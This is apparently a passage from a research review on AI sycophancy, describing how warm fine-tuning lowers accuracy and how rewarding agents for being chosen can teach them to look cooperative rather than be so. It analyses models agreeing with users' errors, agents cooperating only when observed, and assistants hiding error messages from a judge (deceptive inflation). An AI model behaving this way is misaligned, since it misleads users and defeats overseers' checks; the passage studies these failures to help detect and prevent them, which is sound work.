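GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, following instructions printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). GPT-4o had to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend would, with empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and words like "we". It also had to keep every fact, add little and avoid emojis. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the process had worked.

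They trained the models on these conversations with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. For each word in an example reply, training raises the probability that the model will produce that word at that point. Nobody rates the model's own replies, and no reward depends on what a user thinks of them.

The five models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Their replies became much warmer during the first two passes through the examples and changed little after that, so the researchers used the versions from the end of the second pass.

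### Measuring warmth

To measure warmth automatically, the researchers used a score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable a piece of text is after different openings:

warmth = log P(text after a warm opening) − log P(text after a cold opening)

Warm openings include "My friend said" and "My mentor said", while cold ones include "The stranger said" and "The examiner said". A reply scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it is twice as probable after a warm opening as after a cold one, and zero if it is equally probable after both. The score therefore measures how much a reply resembles the way people talk in close relationships. The researchers also asked people to rate replies, and they found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

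The automatic score may be unreliable. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could pick the more empathetic of two replies, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, it agreed with people only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suspect that the score responds more to length than to empathy, at least in short texts. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, but the result is poor enough that the score needs human ratings to support it.

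### How accuracy changed

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). They used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o marked the answers. In a check of 235 answers, GPT-4o's marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

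Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate an average increase of 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. In its summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

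The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, for example by saying that nothing was going right, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no detectable difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. Both kinds of model then made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also made an emotional remark, the gap was 12.1 points.

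Only about 3.4 points of this 11-point gap come from sycophancy, the warm models' greater tendency to follow the user's mistake. The warm models also made more mistakes when the user expressed no false belief. The preprint's statistical model estimates the gap at 7.6 points in that case and 11.0 points when the user expressed one.

### Where the 10 to 30 points come from

Ibrahim and colleagues write in their abstract that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals. That range fits only the worst cases, and the average increase was 7.43 points. The preprint gives results for each model with 18 kinds of message. The increases range from almost nothing to 27.5 points, and only about a third reach 10 points. Most of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

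The table shows some of these increases, in percentage points.

| Model | Question alone | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Sadness widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one model will respond to an unhappy user. GPT-4o's error rate increased the least overall, but it made few mistakes to begin with, so its rate on the unmodified questions still rose by about half, from 8.2% to 12.2%.

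### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the warm Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

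These results make a general loss of knowledge or safety training an unlikely explanation for the larger models' errors. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably miss the problem, as happened with the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval. The tests may not reveal it because multiple-choice questions leave little room for a friendly reply, although the researchers say they don't know which features of a task bring out the errors.

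Reply length explained little of the increase in errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877. Longer replies were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase of 6.99 points.

They also fine-tuned three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have performed worse too.

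Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the original versions of these three models to be warm. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less and not consistently. In the preprint, the prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by 4.1 points on unmodified questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b became 4.4 points more accurate on unmodified questions, and lost accuracy mainly when the user combined a false belief with sadness or anger. So a model can sound warm and still answer accurately, at least when the user hasn't suggested a wrong answer.

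### Whether the rewriting changed the content

The comparison would be unfair if GPT-4o had introduced mistakes while rewriting the replies, because the warm models would have learned from worse answers. The researchers checked only 50 of the warm replies, about 1.4%. However, according to the preprint, they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual mistakes from the first rewrite should therefore also appear in the cold replies, yet the cold models stayed accurate.

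This control could have missed a subtler change. Suppose a reply says "No, that's wrong" and the warm version says "I can see why you'd think that, though it isn't quite right". Both reject the claim, but the second does so less firmly. A model trained on many such rewrites might learn to correct people less clearly, even if the rewrites preserve every fact. In that case, part of the loss of accuracy would come from the warm style itself, and no rewriting instruction could fully separate the two.

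### A comparison with unchanged replies

The cold models also leave a gap in the argument because a cold style isn't neutral. Training on short, direct answers might improve accuracy and hide damage from the fine-tuning itself. Shi and colleagues therefore added models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. Their study used 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and three models with about eight billion parameters each, roughly the size of the smallest model in the Nature study.

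The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three question sets that most closely match those in the earlier study.

| Model and training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama, warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen, unchanged | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen, warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek, warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

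Accuracy fell by about six points on average, whether the replies were warm or unchanged. According to the abstract, the root cause is the shift to a different kind of training data, not warmth. The main text's more moderate explanation, that both the data and the tone caused the losses, fits the results better, because warm replies did more harm than unchanged ones in some comparisons and less in others.

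This objection is serious for the small-model results, because the Nature study had no cold version of Llama-8b, which was also the only model to lose general knowledge. The objection is weaker for the larger models, because cold training on the same conversations did them little or no harm. Shi and colleagues also used a higher learning rate than the Nature study and almost ten times as many conversations, both of which could make fine-tuning more disruptive.

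A general loss of accuracy also wouldn't explain why sadness widened the gap while happiness and anger didn't. A neutral version of Qwen-32b or Llama-70b still needs to be tested with the same sad remarks and false beliefs.

*Emergent sycophancy*, a smaller replication posted on LessWrong, did include a neutral version. It trained models on warm, cold and unaltered replies, then tested them in conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. The warm model went along with the delusions more than the neutral one, and the cold model less. The test used only nine conversation scripts, and the author thought the models' replies felt more similar than different.

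The author had less success replicating the original test of false beliefs. Adding a user's wrong answer improved about as many of the model's answers as it made worse. The author couldn't use the original code or data, so differences in the replication may explain the result. The post also notes that some TruthfulQA questions are hard to mark fairly. For example, if asked what happens when you open an umbrella indoors, a model that answers "people say it brings bad luck" may be marked wrong for not mentioning that you might knock something over.

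### Sycophancy without a reward for approval

The models in earlier sections became agreeable because training rewarded agreement. The models in the Nature study only learned to imitate warm text, and most of the examples didn't involve correcting a user. If the result holds, a developer can make a model more sycophantic by training it to sound warm, even without collecting any ratings.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this happens because warmth and accommodation occur together in human writing. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting other people. A language model learns these patterns from its initial training text, so making it warmer may also make it more accommodating.

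As a hypothetical example, suppose friends let 40% of each other's mistakes pass and strangers let 10% pass. A model that starts out writing like a stranger will correct most mistakes. If fine-tuning makes it write halfway between a stranger and a friend, it will let 25% pass, even if no fine-tuning example contains an uncorrected mistake.

The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Another possibility, the researchers suggest, is that human raters had already rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training, and that fine-tuning strengthened what the models had learned. All five models, and GPT-4o, which rewrote the examples, had been through further training before the study began. The study therefore removes the reward for approval only from the final stage of training.

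Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning base models, which have had no training on human preferences. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in a prompt, which suggests that models can learn at least some sycophancy from ordinary text.

A third possibility is that a reply's friendly opening influences the rest of it. A language model writes one word at a time, based partly on what it has already written, so a reply that begins with praise may be more likely to continue with agreement. *Emergent sycophancy* gives this idea some support. Asking GPT-4o to add compliments to its replies had a stronger effect than training a model on replies that began with a compliment but were otherwise unchanged. Those training examples taught the model to continue as if it had not given the compliment.

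Whatever the cause, the warm models fit the definition of performed warmth in one respect, because they seemed better intentioned while giving less accurate answers. But the study didn't measure how users felt or fared afterwards, and a sad user might also have found comfort in the reply.

### How commercial training differs

The University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026), says the training process resembles one that many companies use. The paper is more cautious, saying that commercial methods vary and are mostly secret, and that large developers may combine several kinds of training in ways that protect accuracy. But the researchers expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs.

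In a small test of reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a reward based mainly on how empathetic another language model judged its replies to be, with smaller terms for length and quality. Its empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on general knowledge fell by six points, as did its score on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Medical accuracy rose by two points and mathematics didn't change. This was a single training run on one small model, but rewarding empathy seems to have lowered some of the model's other scores here too, even though the quality term included a judgement of accuracy.

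### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

The abstract of the Nature paper says that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", which leaves open whether developers can achieve both by working on both. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate*, Ibrahim says she doesn't think the takeaway is that "warmth is bad". The paper suggests rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

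Shi and colleagues tried to match the training examples to the tasks they would later test, fine-tuning their three models on 4,803 questions from subjects such as mathematics, medicine and mental health. Even when every reply was warm, accuracy on the three question sets in the table above fell by no more than three points. But warmth also changed much less. Llama's empathy score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on warm ShareGPT replies, and Qwen's fell. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can become much warmer without losing accuracy.

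They also trained a version that adapted its tone to the subject, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for mistaken users and warm ones for emotional support. All three models scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty under pressure with this training than with uniform warmth. Since the questions were the same, this suggests that uniform warmth makes models less honest under pressure and that choosing when to be warm can reduce this effect.

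Prompts gave a similar result. When Shi and colleagues prompted Llama-8b to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, its empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78 and its accuracy on common misconceptions rose from 74% to 80%. A prompt that put emotional connection first raised empathy to 4.69 but lowered accuracy to 68%.

Current models can also be too cold, especially when a prompt stresses accuracy. *FIGS (2026)* tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where some users needed correcting and others deserved support. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that stressed accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but all except Kimi K3 also failed significantly more often to give warranted support. This still happened with two of the four assistants tested with a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth.

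### Steering a model from the inside

Another approach is to change a model's internal activity while it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. To find a direction associated with warmth, researchers can average the activations for warm replies and subtract the average for cold ones. They then add this direction to the activations as the model works:

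new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. In principle, a developer could push towards warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time.

The warmth and sycophancy directions may overlap. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the usual remedy. If the sycophancy direction is (1, 0) and the warmth direction is (0.6, 0.8), adding the warmth direction also moves the activations 0.6 units towards sycophancy. Subtracting (0.6, 0) from the warmth direction leaves (0, 0.8), which should add warmth without changing sycophancy.

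*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that, on its own, steering a model away from sycophancy sharply reduced its warmth. Steering towards warmth at the same time didn't make up for the loss, even after the researchers had removed the overlap between the two directions. Removing the overlap guarantees only that the directions are mathematically separate, not that their effects on the model's behaviour will be.

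Steering a model against sycophancy can also reduce justified agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering made a model less likely to agree with users on either side of an issue. Its agreement with correct statements of fact, including that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because a model that never agrees with users would appear free of sycophancy.

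Other results are more encouraging. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise, each of which could be changed without disrupting the others. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions taken from a model playing different roles can reduce sycophancy about as well as one built for that purpose. These results may differ from the dual-stance result because of the models, the examples or how the researchers calculated the directions.

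Warmth may have separable parts too. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found that researchers can steer empathy but that no single direction captures it. Developers might therefore be able to strengthen the parts that help a model recognise how someone feels without strengthening those that make it defer to that person. To test this, researchers would need to vary each part separately, then measure how often the model agrees with true and false claims and whether people still find its replies warm.

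## When being chosen rewards cooperation and when it rewards appearance

A reward for being chosen can teach an agent to cooperate only if cooperating makes people more likely to choose it. That depends on what the people choosing know about the agent's behavior, and their knowledge varied widely across the seven cases.

| Case | Who chose | What they saw before choosing | Had they felt the consequences? | What training rewarded | Did conduct and appearance part? |
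|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Human players | A full game with the agent | Yes | Game points, not choices | Rarely |
| Democratic AI | Simulated voters in training, people in tests | Contributions and payouts over ten rounds under each rule | Yes | Simulated votes | Little sign of it |
| Trust game with bots | Human selectors | One written reply per candidate, and the results of earlier rounds | Not of the current choice | Nothing during the study | Yes, but the bots were more generous than people expected |
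| Advice on personal conflicts | People using an assistant | The assistant's replies | No | Nothing during the study | Yes: people preferred replies that left them less willing to repair the conflict |
| Training on simulated approval | Programs standing in for users, customers or evaluators | Replies or pitches, and in one study the outcome too | Only in that study | Ratings and choices | Yes with immediate ratings, much less with later ones |
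| GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick | ChatGPT users and leaderboard visitors | Replies | Rarely | GPT-4o: several signals, including users' ratings. Maverick: conversational appeal, by an undisclosed method | Yes for GPT-4o, unclear for Maverick |
| Warm fine-tuning | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Imitation of warm replies | Yes: the models became warmer but less accurate |

Agents' appearance matched their conduct most closely in Coins and Democratic AI, where people chose after playing a whole game and experiencing its results. The two differed most often where people judged text before seeing its consequences.

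The table can't show that better information caused this difference, because the cases also differ in other ways. For example, the agents in Coins and the rule in Democratic AI couldn't talk, so they had few ways to seem better than they were. Only the shopping study by Liang and colleagues changed the timing of the customer's rating while keeping the task the same. In four of the cases, researchers didn't train anything on choices, so those rows give little evidence about what an agent would learn from being chosen.

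### A small model of being chosen

A simple model can show how observation affects what an agent learns. It is only an illustration, with numbers picked to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose the chance that a person chooses an agent is

P(chosen) = p0 + αd + qba

where p0 is the agent's chance if it does nothing to win the person over. The display d is 1 if the agent does something that seems warm, such as sending a friendly message, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α is how much the display adds to the agent's chance. Similarly, a is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. The chooser observes a share q of the agent's acts and gives weight b to what they observe.

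Being chosen adds V to the agent's training reward, and cooperating subtracts c. Cooperating also raises the chance of being chosen by qb, which adds qbV on average, so it increases the agent's expected reward when qbV is greater than c.

If V is 10, b is 0.5 and c is 2, cooperation benefits the agent when q, the share of its acts the chooser observes, is above 2 / (0.5 × 10), or 0.4. At 80%, the agent gains 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 from cooperating and gives up 2. At 20%, it still gives up 2 but gains only 1.

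The next table adds a warm display that costs nothing, with p0 and α both at 0.2. It shows the agent's average reward after subtracting the cost of cooperating.

| What the agent does | Chooser observes 80% of acts | Chooser observes 20% of acts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Warm display only | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperation only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

The most rewarding behaviour includes the warm display in both columns, but cooperation only in the first. A developer who read only the agent's messages couldn't tell which of the two behaviours it had learned.

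With 20% of acts observed, an agent banned from displaying warmth would still learn to keep everything, because that earns it 2 and cooperating earns it 1. In this model, people's liking for warmth doesn't affect whether cooperating earns more than keeping everything, although it would if displaying warmth took time away from helping.

The results of Coins give a rough idea of the size of qb. In the third study by McKee and colleagues, people rated the prosocial agents 1.35 points warmer than the selfish ones, and each point multiplied the odds of another game by 2.10. These figures imply that being prosocial multiplied the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an even chance of being chosen to 73%. If this whole effect came from what people saw the agents do, qb was about 0.23. An agent would then gain from cooperating only if being chosen were worth more than four times what it gave up by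 cooperating.

People also observe a larger share of some kinds of conduct than of others. McKee and colleagues compare partner choice to commuters deciding whether to switch to self-driving cars after a few rides. The commuters can tell whether the car brakes smoothly, but they learn almost nothing about how often it crashes. A reward based on their decisions would therefore improve the braking much more reliably than it would prevent rare crashes.

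An agent may not benefit from an act even when people see it. Jiang and colleagues compare their trust game to buying souvenirs in a tourist spot, where the buyer and seller are unlikely to meet again. The candidates were anonymous, so a generous return did little to improve a candidate's chances of being chosen later.

The threshold of 0.4 also holds only if the agent can't tell which acts the chooser will see. An agent that can tell earns more by cooperating only when seen, because it gives up 2 each time it cooperates but gets 5 back only if the act is visible. Letting people see more would make such an agent cooperate more often, but it still wouldn't cooperate in private, so spot checks need to be unpredictable.

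The rule in Democratic AI had no direct way to treat people better just before a vote, because Koster and colleagues gave it no memory and didn't include the round number in its inputs.

### When cooperation costs the agent nothing

An agent rewarded only for being chosen loses no reward by returning coins, so c is zero. Cooperation then increases the agent's reward whenever people see at least some of it and like what they see.

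The reward then has no direct effect on acts that nobody sees. The agent's private behavior depends on the rest of its training, including how the starting model behaved and whether habits learned while observed carry over.

Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping conversations, then tested them on general benchmarks for truthfulness, invented information and sycophancy. Models trained on ratings given after the outcome did better on these benchmarks than those trained on immediate ratings, which did worse than before training. No customer was rating the benchmark answers, so honesty learned from the shopping conversations seems to have carried over to other settings.

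But an agent's good habits may not carry over to situations it can tell apart from those where it learned them. The models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with most simulated users and badly with the few who rewarded bad behaviour.

Cooperation may be hard to learn if people seldom see it, even when it requires no sacrifice from the agent. Suppose that cooperating raises an agent's chance of being chosen from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 400 choices for each version of the agent. If cooperating raises the chance only to 41%, the researcher would need about 38,000. A learning algorithm has to detect the same small difference in equally noisy choices.

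In practice, even a chat assistant often has to do more work or accept a penalty to cooperate. Checking a fact may take extra steps, and a developer who penalises long replies will penalise a careful explanation more than a quick reassurance.

### When the chooser dislikes being helped

So far, b has been positive, meaning that people are more likely to choose an agent they see cooperating. But a person who asks whether they were right to shout at a friend may not welcome an honest answer. If b is −0.5 and the person observes 80% of the agent's acts, honesty lowers the agent's chance of being chosen by 0.4 and its expected reward by 4. The agent earns more by agreeing with the person, so rewarding it for being chosen trains it to be sycophantic.

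The agent loses more by being honest when the person notices more of its honest remarks. If the person noticed only 20% of them, the agent would lose 1 instead of 4. Showing people more of an agent's conduct is therefore useful only if they approve of the conduct the developer wants.

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic advice, not just people who are vulnerable or inexperienced with technology. If so, a developer can't fix the reward only by excluding the ratings of a few gullible users.

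The sign of b can change over time, since someone may resent a warning about a bad purchase at first and be grateful for it a month later. Waiting helps less when the honest advice mainly benefits someone else.

### What people assume about acts they can't see

In the small model, a hidden act has no effect on the choice, but real choosers guess what they haven't seen, and training can exploit those guesses. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches when the judge sees only part of what an AI system does. It assumes that the judge tends to prefer the behaviour the judge believes went better. Under that assumption, ordinary RLHF trains the system to make its behaviour look as good as possible, given the judge's beliefs.

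In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the user sees no message about a package, the assistant may not have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

Suppose, with invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −10 because nobody fixes it, and leaving the package alone is worth 0. If the user sees no error message and thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant hid a failure, they value the result at 0.3 × (−10) = −3. That is better than a visible failure, so their preference teaches the assistant to hide errors. If they think the chance is 70%, they value the result at −7 and prefer an honest error message.

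Lang and colleagues derived a formula for how suspicious the user must be before the assistant stops hiding errors. In their simulations, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the formula predicted.

Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation, because it makes the judge overestimate how well the system did. Too much suspicion can lead to a different problem, which they call overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the user doubts that it happened, the assistant learns to print a long report that the user would prefer not to read. They compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

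They prove that these problems are hard to avoid when the same events always look the same to the judge. If a system's behaviour looks best to the judge but is not, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with behaviour that is actually best but does not look best.

In the coin game, an overjustifying agent might send long messages about its own generosity when the player would rather start the next round. People would choose it for generosity that is partly real, but its messages would waste their time.

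One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge could see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge in four small examples. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, while the adjusted version found it in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method also requires the developer to know what the judge believes about hidden events, which is much harder with real people.

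Sometimes even perfect knowledge of those beliefs isn't enough. If two outcomes always look identical to people, the developer can't learn from any number of their choices how much better one is than the other. The developer has to let people see more or measure the outcome some other way.

### Why fluent writing is weak evidence

A chooser can still learn something about an agent's hidden conduct from a warm display if the display is harder for an uncooperative agent to produce. This idea comes from signalling theory, which economists usually trace to Michael Spence's work in 1973. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies it to job applications. Any worker can improve their chances by putting more effort into an application, but the effort is easier for able workers, so only they find it worthwhile. Employers can then learn about a worker's ability from the application.

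In the small model, a warm display raises the chance of being chosen by 0.2, which is worth 2. Suppose making the display lowers a cooperative agent's payoff by 1 and an uncooperative agent's by 3. Only the cooperative agent gains by making it, so the chooser can rely on it as a sign of cooperation. If the reduction is 0.1 for each, both will make the display and the chooser learns nothing. Raising the reduction equally for both doesn't help, because at 3 neither agent will make the display.

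The considerate behaviour in Coins meets this condition because a selfish agent gives up a point whenever it leaves a partner's coin alone, while a prosocial agent under the standard rules is better off leaving it. A friendly sentence doesn't, because a language model can write one just as easily whether it is about to return the coins or keep them.

Writing used to be a better signal because it took people time. Galdin and Silbert studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. Before language models became widely available, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, in a sample where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored applications reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

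After language models spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where applications revealed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models.

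In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data from the same website to study the introduction of its AI tool. The correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance that the employer would contact the worker fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, probably because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it. People who wrote careful letters themselves therefore lost some of the benefit of their effort.

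Employers instead relied more on workers' reputations on the site, which are harder to fake. The correlation between reputation scores and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, a result they consider preliminary.

These studies concern workers' skill rather than warmth, but they show how quickly writing can lose its value as evidence once it becomes easy to produce. Warm messages from a language model have been easy to produce from the start.

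A bot's writing style can reveal its generosity by accident. In the first trust experiment, longer replies were a clue that a bot was generous, but only because nobody had trained selfish bots to write long replies too.

A deposit would be harder to imitate. Suppose a candidate promises to return 15 points and puts down 15 of its own, which it gets back only if it keeps the promise. This would deter an AI agent from making false promises only if losing the deposit reduced the agent's training reward or cost its developer money.

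A record of past behaviour also rewards cooperation, because an uncooperative agent can build a good one only by cooperating. But the record must belong to the agent that people are choosing. Disclosing that an agent is a bot helps people learn how bots in general behave, but a bot can still shed a bad record if it can start again under a new name.

### An experiment to separate the two outcomes

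Researchers can't tell from an agent's popularity whether it has learned to help its partners or only to look helpful. To find out, they need to measure what the agent does when helping no longer improves its chances of being chosen.

Researchers could begin with four copies of one language model playing the trust game. Each copy sends a message, receives coins and decides how many to return. Its reward includes the coins it keeps, so cooperating by returning coins reduces that part of the reward. Three of the copies also earn a bonus based on people's judgements.

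| Version | Bonus added to the coins kept |
|---|---|
| Game reward | None |
| Warmth rating | How warm a person finds the agent after reading its message |
| Immediate choice | Whether a person chooses the agent after reading its message |
| Choice after consequences | Whether a person chooses the agent again after seeing what it returned |

The warmth ratings and immediate choices come at the same point in the game, so comparing them would show the effect of asking for a choice instead of a rating. Comparing immediate choices with choices made after consequences would show the effect of seeing the returns. The researchers would need to give the bonuses the same average and spread, and repeat the training several times in case one run is unusual.

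The researchers would train programs to predict people's judgements and collect new judgements as the agents changed. Suppose they collect 2,000 judgements for each of the three bonuses in each of three cycles, or 18,000 in total. In the first Coins study by McKee and colleagues, a session of 12 games cost an average of $9.93 in pay and bonuses. At that rate, with one judgement per game, 18,000 judgements would cost about $15,000, not counting recruitment fees or the final tests.

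To test choices made after the consequences, the researchers could show people 80% of the returns in some training runs and 20% in others, without telling the agent which ones. If the small model is roughly right, the agent should become more generous when people see more of its returns. The exact threshold would depend on how strongly real people respond to what they see.

The researchers would then test all the agents with new people, measure how many coins the partners end up with, and have separate readers rate how warm the messages seem. If the agent trained on immediate choice seems warmer than the one trained on game reward but returns no more coins, it has learned performed warmth.

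If the agent also returns more coins, the reward can't directly explain the extra generosity, because the partner chooses before the agent returns anything. The agent may have learned to make larger promises while retaining the starting model's habit of keeping them. The researchers could check this by training the agent longer to see whether the habit lasts, since breaking promises would earn it more coins.

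In some test rounds, the researchers would tell the agent that its partner won't see how much it returned until the whole study is over. If the version trained on choices made after consequences returns as much as in visible rounds, its cooperation has carried over to situations where no choice rewards it. If it returns much less, it has learned to cooperate when people are watching.

An agent might also return the same amount because it doesn't understand that the round is hidden. The researchers could rule this out by asking it a separate question whose correct answer depends on whether the partner can see the return. They could also continue training with rounds marked as hidden or visible. If the agent then returns less in hidden rounds but still returns a lot in visible ones, its earlier generosity probably depended on not knowing which acts people would see.

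**The end of the interaction.** During training, each game would end at an unpredictable point, so the agent could always be chosen again. In the test, the researchers would announce the last round in advance, which makes V zero. If the agent then returns less, its cooperation depended on the prospect of being chosen again. Such an agent could still be a good partner in a long relationship, but people shouldn't trust it with a large final payment.

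If returns stay high until the end, the agent has a more general habit of sharing. The researchers would need to compare it with the starting model to find out whether training it to be chosen produced that habit. If the starting model already shared generously in the last round, the new training would explain little of the agent's sharing.

Finally, the researchers would test for costs to third parties by letting the agent take six coins from an absent player to give its partner four extra. The partner might then choose the agent again, but the partner and the absent player together would have lost two coins. If the version trained on choices after consequences does this more often than the game-reward version, its training has taught it to benefit its partner at other people's expense. It could do this even if it passed the tests with hidden returns and last rounds.

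In half of these rounds, the partner would learn where the extra coins came from. If the agent takes fewer coins in those rounds, partners' disapproval has given the absent player some protection, but only when the partner knows about the harm. If the agent takes as many coins in both kinds of round, partners didn't mind enough to change their choices, or the agent hasn't learned that they mind.

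This test resembles a common commercial situation. El and Zou point out that misleading advertising and disinformation usually harm the public, while the organisation using the AI system gains from its success. The researchers could repeat the training and let the absent player also choose whether to allow the agent into another game. If the agent then stopped taking the coins, the earlier harm would have come from leaving that player out of the choice.
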